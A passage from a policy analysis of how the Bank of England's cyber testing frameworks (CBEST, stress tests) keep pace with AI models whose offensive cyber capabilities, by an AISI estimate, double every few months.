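This objection applies to the revision of CBEST only if testers start using such agents on live systems. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating the framework to reflect attackers' changing capabilities, but this could just mean new scenarios for human testers. That would be safer, but people may not be able to match an agent's speed or try as many routes, so the test might miss part of what the Bank wants to prepare for.

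### Models that change faster than supervisory cycles

The Bank's current stress test will take about 15 months from its start to the publication of its lessons. If the length of cyber task that the best models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow about ninefold in that time. The EU's threat-led tests follow an even slower three-year cycle.

The authorities' evidence is already out of date. The Bank's July report, which used data up to 25 June, noted that the latest models had completed only small, undefended ranges. Less than six months later, two newer models had taken over Zero Energy despite its automatic protection. The Bank's advice has held up better, because it warned firms not to assume that the models' limitations would last.

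A range test loses much of its value once every new model succeeds, and a threat-led test depends on how well the testers imitate current attackers. A stress exercise goes out of date more slowly because it concentrates on recovery. If a bank finds in 2027 that it needs three days to rebuild its payment system, that will remain a problem whichever model an attacker uses.
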